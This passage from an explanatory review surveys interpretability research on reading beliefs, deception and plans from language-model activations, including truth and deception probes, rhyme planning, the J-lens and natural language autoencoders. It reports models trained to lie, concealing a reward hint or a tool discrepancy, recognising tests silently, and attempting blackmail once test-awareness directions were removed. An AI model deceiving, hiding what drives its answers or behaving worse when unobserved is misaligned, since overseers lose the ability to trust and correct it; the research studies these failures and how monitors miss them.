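Haller and colleagues call these standardised slopes. With one predictor, a standardised slope can't normally fall below −1, so the numbers are more useful for comparing conditions than for measuring how much AUC was lost. The table covers the simple statements. On MMLU, both activation probes declined more steeply than they did on those statements for five of the ten models, and the slope reached −5.30 for the neural-network probe on Llama 3.1 70B.

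The effect on probe performance depended on the type of rewrite. Typing errors, punctuation and Yoda's word order hurt performance in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. Translation also hurt performance, even though it didn't measurably raise perplexity. Negation had no effect on either activation probe, so the earlier failures with "not" probably came from the probes rather than the model's representation.

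### Shallow knowledge or shallow probes?

Haller and colleagues conclude that language models learn shallow representations of truth that depend on a statement's resemblance to their training data. Their best argument is that performance also declines when they ask the model directly. That method doesn't use a trained probe that could cause the decline, so Llama 3.1 8B does seem worse at recognising a true statement when the text is garbled.

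This argument is weaker for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. On all four datasets, its own answers worsened less steeply than the probes of its activations did. The model could evidently still use information that the probes detected poorly.

The choice of layer may explain part of this. The researchers picked the best layer for each dataset using the original statements, then used the same layer for the rewritten ones. If a model needs more layers to process misspelt text, a probe at that layer will read its internal state too early. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark had already found something similar for logic, with probes working better at later layers as statements combined more claims with words like "and".

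The rewrites also don't always preserve meaning. A typing error in a date or a chemical symbol can make a true statement false, and machine translation makes mistakes. Any method of judging truth, including asking a person, would then do worse.

The exceptions are hard to interpret too. Gemma's nearly flat slopes suggest that brittleness isn't universal, but a slope can also be flat because the probe performed poorly to begin with. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason, as its initial AUC was 0.59. The subjects with the steepest declines included European and world history, whose questions come with passages about ten times as long as those in marketing or sociology. That length may matter more than how models learn history.

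Their experiments are decent evidence for the weak form of the claim about surface information, because wording strongly affects how easily a probe can read a statement's truth from a given layer. They are much weaker evidence that a model's knowledge consists of wording. To show that, the researchers would have to find statements that a model still judges correctly but whose truth no probe can recover from any layer.

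### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A probe can also fail completely when the information it was meant to find is still easy to read. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. To play well, the model must tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes every round so no letter has a fixed meaning.

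In ally rounds, the true value and the expected answer are the same. A probe trained only on those rounds might track either. In rival rounds they are opposites, which leads to a simple identity for any such probe:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it gave rivals a false answer every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally rounds had an AUC for truth of only 0.006 in rival rounds. A probe trained on both kinds of round scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth.

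This is the same problem as with Paris and France. Two properties always agreed in the training data, and the probe's direction tracked the wrong one when they differed. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so separating truth from the expected answer may not explain all of the improvement. However, its success shows that truth could still be read from the model's internal states.

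It is less clear that this truth was anything like a belief. The prompt states the secret value, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to compare two quantities to work out the value. A probe of Gemma stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 at a later layer, which suggests it read the result of a computation. But the model in that version was following written instructions to deceive, and it deceived rivals only some of the time. Attempts to train the behaviour with rewards failed.

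Retraining a probe for each prompt can falsely suggest that a model's internal states have changed. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 differently worded prompts and trained a new probe on ally rounds for each one. In rival rounds, the AUC of these probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single fixed probe, trained once with another prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14 prompts. For one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, although both were perfect on ally rounds. The low scores therefore came largely from retraining the probe rather than from a change inside the model.

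### A change of style

Style can coincide with honesty in a probe's training data, just as the expected answer does. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes to detect deception in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean examples, but their scores fell sharply when the style changed. Probes trained on varied styles averaged between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they hadn't seen.

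If the model had represented deception only through style, training the probes on more varied data couldn't have helped them with a new style. So the original probes relied on style even though the activations contained something more general. Kumar reached this conclusion partly because larger models' probes had seemed more fragile at first, and that pattern turned out to depend on the training data. Llama 3.1 70B's steep decline in Haller and colleagues' experiments may have a similar explanation, although nobody has tested this.

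Recovering the more general signal took at least five dimensions, and the best single direction reached an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports a similar result. The directions that a probe weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of its training data, while those that worked on new data seemed to encode deception more abstractly. Using a language model to select the more abstract directions closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best possible selection on an insider-trading test, but only 25% on a test where models deliberately underperform.

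Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of instructions in the training data explained about 70% of the variation in how well deception probes performed. Some earlier probes had flagged harmless creative writing as deceptive.

### Fifteen characters who get the facts wrong

A truth probe should mark a false statement as false even when the speaker believes it, as when an ancient astronomer says that the Sun circles the Earth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases by having three models play 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with the facts, including a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer, a flat-earther and a medieval physician. One question for the astronomer was "Does the Earth travel around the Sun once each year?" The researchers collected the character's false answer and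 the ordinary assistant's true one. The final set, checked by hand, had 8,916 answers.

They tried eight probes from earlier work. Three came from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). One used contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, another simple role-playing scenarios, and the third compared the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?" Most of the eight seemed to work, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false answer followed a character's, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which prompt came before the answer.

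The researchers therefore put both answers after the same character's prompt. The table shows what happened to some of the probes:

| What the probe's training data contrasted | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, some with "not" | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
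| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, some against instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column comes from a test where the correct answer disobeys an instruction. For example, the prompt is to compute 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. One answer is "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, and the other is "[11]", which is incorrect but has the right ones. The earlier probes in the table all tended to rank the incorrect answer higher. In most of their training data, the honest answers also followed instructions, and the probes evidently learned to detect obedience.

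Inserting answers that the model wouldn't have given might by itself have worsened the probes' results. To check, the researchers put both answers after the assistant's prompt instead. Most of the probes improved, and the one based on "Did you lie?" went from 0.328 to 0.991. The problem seems to be that when the model is told to act as a flat-earther, a true answer is both unlikely and against its instructions.

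The bottom row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They trained it on simple facts and on questions where the prompt demands a false answer, such as an order to always answer "No" followed by "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" Here they labelled "Yes" as the honest reply. The probe's perfect score in the last column is expected because they designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. The 0.976 on role-play is more impressive because the training data contained none.

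The token at which a probe reads the activation also made a large difference. One earlier probe scored 0.628 when it read the last token of the statement and 0.900 when it read the marker that ends the assistant's turn, with the same training statements. Haller and colleagues also read from the last token of each statement, so some of the apparent brittleness they found could come from reading at a poor position.

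On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed all the researchers' tests for misleading properties almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed a character's prompt. Some other property, which nobody has identified, must have affected its results. The new probe did worst on fictional characters, with an AUC of only 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter. The researchers suggest that models were trained on so much text about such worlds that facts about those worlds are entangled with facts about ours.

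### True, widely believed or asserted

The persona test separates truth from assertion. When the astronomer asserts that the Sun circles the Earth, a probe for truth should give a low score. A probe for assertion should give a high score, and so should a probe for what the astronomer accepts, which is a latent-state belief about the speaker. The new probe's success suggests that it tracks neither what the astronomer asserts nor what the astronomer accepts.

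The test can't separate truth from common belief. Scientists and most other people today accept that the Earth goes round the Sun, and this is the standard view on the websites that models learn from. Von Klinski and colleagues also removed every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. A probe that tracked scientific consensus, or the assistant's usual answers, would therefore have scored just as well.

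Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this problem is hard to avoid. To train or test a probe, researchers need statements that are clearly true or false, and informed opinion agrees with the truth on those statements. They can't use contested claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", even though people want to know whether a model believes them.

Testing a probe on popular misconceptions can partly show what it reads. "People use only a tenth of their brains" is false but widely believed, so a probe that marks it as true may be tracking popularity. But if the model shares the misconception, the probe may be reading the model's belief correctly, even though it gets the truth wrong. We would need independent evidence of what the model believes to tell which had happened.

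In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to obtain such evidence with 13 reasoning models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. The hidden beliefs appeared in the models' chains of thought and carried over to tasks outside the training. The study also tested detectors on 31 open models that were only prompted to lie, and every type of detector did better on more capable models. All the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models.

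Only a detector that read the chain of thought still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), partly because the study had selected models whose chains of thought showed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. This study provides the most direct evidence on the question, but it relies on the chain of thought being a good guide to belief, which is also open to doubt.

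A perfect truth probe would still miss some deception, because a statement can mislead without being false. For example, a thief who says "The safe was empty when the police arrived" may be telling the truth while hiding that he emptied it. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models reliably deceive in this way.

### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

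Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether an internal representation plays the role of a belief. Each standard is a matter of degree, and a representation could do well on some while failing others. Describing a representation as a belief is more useful the better it meets the standards.

Accuracy means that a probe's readings are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. This is required because true beliefs ought to help explain why a model performs well. Many probes are accurate on simple facts, with AUCs above 0.95, but a probe for anything that coincides with truth on those facts would be accurate too.

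Coherence is a harder requirement, under which a probe's scores should respect logic and stay the same when a statement is reworded. A probe that gives "Paris is in France" a high score should give its negation a low score, and the same method should work on two claims joined with "and". It should also give "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" the same score. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements now handle "not" fairly well, but typing errors and translation still cause trouble. Haller and colleagues trained a separate probe for each rewrite, which tests whether truth remains readable but not whether the same probe gives a statement and its translation the same score.

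A representation is uniform if the same way of reading it works across subjects. Marks and Tegmark found slightly different truth directions even for affirmative and negated statements about cities, and Kumar's deception probes transferred poorly between domains. The best evidence for uniformity comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who trained their probe only on city locations, Spanish word meanings and chemical element symbols but found that it also worked for astronomy, medicine and conspiracy theories. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a partly practical standard, since a model might track truth in a scattered way that current tools can't detect.

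Use is the standard with the least evidence. A belief should affect what the model says, and not just when someone asks it whether a statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user about to go out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushed the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start to recommend the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark's interventions tested something much narrower, the effect on explicit judgements of true and false.

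Jayabahu's steering experiments in the secret-value game suggest that the direction that reads truth best may not be the one that controls the answer. In the Gemma model that always deceived rivals, adding the direction that read truth perfectly made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful. Jayabahu also added directions at different strengths in another Gemma model, which had only been instructed to deceive. In rival rounds where the secret value was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged only from 37% to 52% with the direction that read truth better, but from 16% to 93% with the one trained on ally rounds. Even the larger effect may not come from a representation of truth, because Jayabahu added the same vector in every round, which could have just made the model more likely to answer "1".

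## Can a plan or decision be read from activations before it is written?

A plan is easier to check than a belief because a researcher who reads a planned word from a model's activations can soon see whether the model writes it. The researcher can also change the plan and see whether the text changes.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates what the MLP layers compute. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. We might have expected a model trained on next-token prediction to look for a rhyme only at the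 end of that line.

Decoding "rabbit" at the line break doesn't establish that the model planned the word, because the activation there may just hold the sound of "grab it", from which a probe could compute which words rhyme. The interventions are much better evidence of planning. When the researchers injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of edit at any other token had no effect.

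The state at the line break determined the rhyme word and also shaped the words leading up to it. With "green" injected, a line about rain became "And all the world is wet and green." If the feature had only made "green" more likely at the last position, the line would have read something like "His hunger was like a starving green".

However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some plans, or the model may often write without one. The 70% figure measures how well an injected plan works, not how often the model makes its own, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

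### Where open models keep the rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran a similar test on more than ten open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They trained probes at the line break in a couplet to predict the last word of the second line, which came eight tokens later on average. In general text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. It did far better in couplets, and in all three families the signal at the line break was strongest in the largest models.

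They then replaced the activation at the line break with the one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this swap at layer 33 made the model switch to the other rhyme 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in any other model, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, even though probes could read the rhyme at the line break. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line. Attention had probably copied some information about that word to the line break, but later computation didn't use it.

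The 63% is a rough figure because it comes from only five pairs of couplets, with rates between 40% and 90%, but the contrast with the other large models is clear. In Gemma, just five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Changing only what those heads carried redirected the rhyme 57% of the time.

Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so Gemma may have stored a sound such as "-ight" without choosing a word such as "night". *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if one representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a" before that word, and deleting such features changes the output. In couplets,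 models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

Steering can make planning look more common than it is. *What's the plan?* reports that steering changed the later rhyme, or the answer to a question, across many models. But a model can follow a plan that a researcher adds even if it wouldn't have made one itself.

### How the J-lens turns an activation into words

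Probing for a rhyme only works if the researcher already suspects the model is planning one. The J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, scores every token in the vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't need to guess beforehand what to look for.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it in two steps. The first measures how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The result is a matrix of derivatives, which the researchers average over positions and over 1,000 texts:

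$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

The second step multiplies an activation by this matrix and then applies the model's usual final step, where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns activations into token scores:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ changed nothing, this would be the logit lens.

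*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, uses the name "Michael Jordan" as an example. After reading the name, a model retrieves facts about him, including his sport, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. Suppose that a small change to the activations along one direction raises the score for "basketball" by 0.6 in a text where a sport must be named later, and by 0.2 and 0.1 in two other texts. The average is 0.3, so the J-lens associates that direction with "basketball" even in a text that never uses the word.

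According to the review, most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens in Anthropic's tests comes from including effects on later tokens. This doesn't show whether the model prepares those tokens in advance, because the breadcrumbs that Wu and colleagues described would also affect later tokens.

### Changing a step that the model never writes

Anthropic's researchers tested the readings by swapping two words' directions at every token position, as they did with "Soccer" and "Rugby". These are some of their results:

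| Task | Swap | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs of the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Finish a couplet whose first line ends in "night" | fight → light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Give the opposite of "small" in Chinese | big → long, both in English | Chinese for "big" | Chinese for "long" |
| Repeat or switch an earlier choice of A | repeat → switch | A | B |

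Like "Texas" in the earlier question about Dallas, "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The couplet meets the stricter standard for planning, because the swap changed "coming" to "morning" before the model reached the rhyme. In another example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

The researchers also tried 50 questions that each need one unspoken step, replacing the concept in that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. A harder test applied the same swap to several questions. For example, replacing France with China should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled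 its strength. It tended to fail where the original concept had been weak in the J-lens.

The direction for "spider" might already contain some of "8". If so, swapping in "ant" would insert part of the new answer, and the result would not be evidence of an intermediate step. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. The review finds this convincing, but its own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B was less clear. On some questions, the two swaps worked about equally well, so "France" and "Paris" might just share a general direction for French things in those cases.

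The J-lens can also show only concepts that have a single token. A model that reads each digit separately has no token for 22, so the lens can't show that number directly. Its readings are lists of words without structure, so a list such as "Sun", "Earth" and "orbit" doesn't show which orbits which. This lack of structure matters less for a plan to write a certain word than for a belief.

It is unclear how small a model can be before the method stops working. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method didn't work on GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. This could mean that GPT-2 lacks such states or that the method fails to find them.

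### Was the answer already in the question?

Being able to read an answer early doesn't always mean the model has decided anything. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, traced this answer with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to the tool's result, but more strongly to its own earlier result.

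The final answer was readable before the model called the tool, but 491 could also be calculated from the question alone. The same problem affects attempts to predict a model's choices before it writes out its reasoning. Suppose a probe predicts with 90% accuracy which tool a model will use. If a classifier that sees only the user's request reaches 87%, information in the request can explain most of the probe's accuracy. A request for tomorrow's weather, for example, will usually lead to a weather tool. We learn more about the decision from cases where the text stays the same but the choice changes.

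The last row of the table is such a case. The prompt said that the previous choice, A, had made the model either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. At the prompt's final full stop, the J-lens showed words for the appropriate strategy. Swapping the strategies in the activations, with the text unchanged, flipped the answer in both directions. However, the model answered with a single letter, so this doesn't show whether a decision can be read before pages of written reasoning.

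A reader's comment on the review gives a rare comparison with a text-only baseline. The commenter used J-lens readings from Qwen2.5 7B to detect whether a model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 and a classifier based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the commenter had set in advance. The lens scored 0.620 without the model's written reasoning, and 0.591 on control texts with no hidden behaviour to find. If guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, the lens detected little more without the written reasoning than it did in the controls.

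Post-training seems to make a model form some of its reactions earlier. Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 and its base model a message from a user whose pain was gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. Partway through the message, the J-lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in Sonnet 4.5, but only words such as "pain" and "feels" in the base model. When the dose was a standard 1,000 mg, the J-lens showed "safe" in Sonnet 4.5 instead, while the base model's words stayed the same.

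Base models show similar reactions once they reach the assistant's reply. While reading the user's message, a base model has to predict the user's next words, but a chatbot can use those token positions to prepare its response.

### Describing an activation in sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in ordinary sentences. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the one being studied. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description, $z$. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

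$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2 \right]$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, so descriptions that lead to better reconstructions become more likely. If always guessing the average activation gave an error of 100 and the NLA's error were 30, it would explain 70% of the variation. The NLAs for three Claude models explained between 60% and 80%.

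This loss doesn't require readable descriptions, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To start them off in plain English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries written by another Claude model. They then tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' meaning.

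The researchers also returned to the carrot poem with Opus 4.6. At the line break, the NLA described a coming rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each of the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other endings were garbled, so the edit didn't give the model a fully coherent new plan.

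This edit may just have made the words "mouse" and "house" more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. Neither word is a number, so the edit probably changed something the model used to make its choice. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

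### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether an AI assistant resorts to blackmail when it learns that the engineer who is about to have it replaced is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the NLA's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

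Nobody can directly check whether the model believed this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the NLA's readings rose and fell when the model's suspicion should. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if any of them referred to a test. They ran three checks:

- They compared evaluations with real use. They flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, but more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test.
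- They steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from a representation of being tested. In six evaluations, the rate of NLA-measured awareness moved in the expected direction.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. An exam question about a chemical compound, for example, became a casual message from someone working in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several of the differences were within the noise.

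The low rate for real coding work is encouraging, because if false alarms occurred independently at 1% of tokens, sampling 50 tokens would flag about 40% of transcripts. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate for coding work could be as high as about 13%, so an evaluation with a rate only slightly above 5% isn't clearly different from coding work. Both flagged coding transcripts were also conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA may sometimes detect the topic of testing rather than the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

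The steering check shows that the NLA can detect a representation of testing that researchers have added, but not that the model formed one by itself. The other two checks change the text, so they need the same kind of baseline as early readings of answers. Someone who saw only the exam question about the compound would probably also guess that it came from a benchmark. Together, the checks are fairly good evidence that Opus 4.6 represents that a text resembles a test, but weaker evidence that it believes it is being tested.

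Anthropic's J-lens researchers went further by testing how such a representation affects Sonnet 4.5's behavior. In a similar blackmail scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens early in the prompt. After the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

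The review considers this result confounded because removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and its written reasoning then influences what it does. But this probably isn't the whole explanation. About 52 of the original runs (29%) never mentioned a test, and none of those ended in blackmail either.

### Fluent descriptions with invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, one description named a specific historical source that the text never mentions. Claims about a text's general themes were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for their themes.

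The inventions persist partly because the loss rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, and a false detail can help if it is related to what the text is about. A wrong source from the right dynasty still indicates that the text concerns Korean history. In the researchers' tests, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction most, and deleting a false but related claim harmed it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to identify which claims were false, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

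Readers can check a description's statements about the text against the text itself, but they can't check a claim that the model is thinking about a reward this way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* is cautious even about statements that concern the text. If a description of a baking recipe says that the text is about dogs, the study calls it implausible but not false, because the model's computation might conceivably have involved dogs.

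The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could guess what a model would probably be thinking in a given situation. It receives only one activation, which limits what it can infer, but that activation may contain enough of the context for a good guess.

A description is most useful when it leads researchers to something they can check another way. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The descriptions alone wouldn't have established the cause, but the researchers searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English with their replies left in the original language.

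### Contents that are close to being said

The J-lens is designed to find states that would make a model say a particular word. Anthropic's researchers define the J-space as the combinations of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25 at a time. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. Most sparse-autoencoder features lie outside it, and these mainly track syntax and other low-level bookkeeping. A researcher who used only the J-lens could therefore think a model's activations are mostly about meaning, even if most of them track syntax.

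The small part that the lens can read seems to matter a lot for reasoning. The researchers built representations of the unspoken steps in 90 questions without using the J-lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the much larger outside part. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the swapped concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

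After researchers removed the strongest J-lens directions across a wide band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 could barely answer questions that required an unwritten intermediate step. It still classified sentiment and judged whether sentences were grammatical about as well as before.

States that the J-lens misses can still control what a model writes. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 text with a fixed line width and asked it to continue. No numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model needs the character count for both tasks, but the count becomes readable as words only when the model has to report or reason with it.

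Similarly, when the next word had to be an adjective, the model produced one without "adjective" appearing in the J-lens. The label appeared only when the researchers asked for the part of speech.

NLAs should be less limited in this way, because a description has to help rebuild the whole activation. But their training started with summaries Claude wrote when asked to list the features a language model would use to predict the coming text. An NLA may therefore describe a state as an expectation about what comes next partly because it learned that style. In the carrot poem, changing the rhyme is better evidence of a plan than the description's wording.

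Anthropic's researchers warn that enough training could also make a harmful behaviour automatic. Like the line breaks, it might then control what the model writes without any word for it appearing in the J-lens.

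## What can be inferred when a reading says a model believes or intends something?

An activation reading is a number, or a list of words or features. A person interprets it as "the model thinks this is false", and that interpretation can be wrong even if the reading is accurate. To check the interpretation, we have to work out what else could have produced the same reading, then change the text, the labels or the network so that the explanations predict different results.

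### A shopkeeper who is right by accident

Suppose a chatbot is writing a comic story about a shopkeeper who believes, as many people do, that goldfish forget everything within seconds. To sell a large tank, the shopkeeper tells a customer, "A goldfish forgetteth not for many a month." The shopkeeper is lying, but the sentence is true, because goldfish can remember things for months. A truth probe gives the sentence a low score, and the monitoring software displays "the model thinks this is false".

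Perhaps the model does think so. But the low score could also come from the old-fashioned wording, the word "not", the shopkeeper's dishonesty, or the popular belief that the sentence contradicts. Each of these has its own test:

| Rival reading | Test | Result if the rival reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual wording | Write "A goldfish does not forget for many months" | The score rises |
| Negation | Change that to "A goldfish remembers for many months" | The score rises at this step |
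| The speaker's lie | Keep the original sentence, but have the shopkeeper believe it | The score rises |
| A common misconception | Probe other truths that contradict popular beliefs but that the model clearly knows | These score low too |

The modern wording keeps the "not", so a change in the score can't be due to a change in negation. Changing one thing at a time can still miss the effects of combinations. A probe might handle archaic English and negation separately but fail when a passage contains both. The archaic wording, the negation and the lie can each be present or absent, which makes eight versions of the passage. A researcher could score all eight for a few dozen facts and average the effect of each change.

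The misconception is the hardest to deal with because the model might share it, and only evidence from outside the probe can settle whether it does. We could start by asking the model directly, but a better test is a task that depends on the fact without mentioning it, such as deciding how often to retrain a goldfish that has learned to swim through a hoop. A model that recommends a lesson every minute probably shares the misconception. If it recommends one every few weeks and the probe still gives the sentence a low score, the probe is more likely to be tracking popular opinion.

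The model may also treat the sentence as false only within this story, where goldfish could be as forgetful as the shopkeeper thinks. Moving the sentence to a pet-care manual would test this possibility.

### How much do the words alone give away?

An easy and very informative check is to train a classifier on the text alone, using the same examples and labels as the probe. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording.

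If a probe outperforms a classifier that only counts words, it isn't just picking up vocabulary, but grammar and word order could still explain its accuracy. A language model that reads the text and guesses the answer is much harder to beat, but a tie with it is weaker evidence that the probe tracks only wording, because the language model may have understood the text. For example, anyone who reads "What is the capital of France?" can predict that a capable model will represent Paris somewhere in its activations, but that doesn't mean the activations encode only the question's wording.

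There is also a limit on what any activation can add. For a given model, the text so far determines the activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. If $X$ is the text, $H$ the activation and $V$ any property we want to know about, then

$$I(V;H) \le I(V;X)$$

so the activation never contains more information about the property than the text does. It can only make the information easier to read. A text classifier with enough power and enough examples could in principle match any probe.

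We can avoid this problem by keeping the text the same and changing the model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of a model on documents in which goldfish forget within seconds, and another on documents in which they remember for months. A text-only classifier must give a sentence the same score in both cases. If a probe scores it differently for the two models, and in the direction that matches their training, the difference must come from the models. Tests on Cooney's 13 models, which had learned to say the opposite of what they believe, come close to this design, and the detectors that used activations did poorly.

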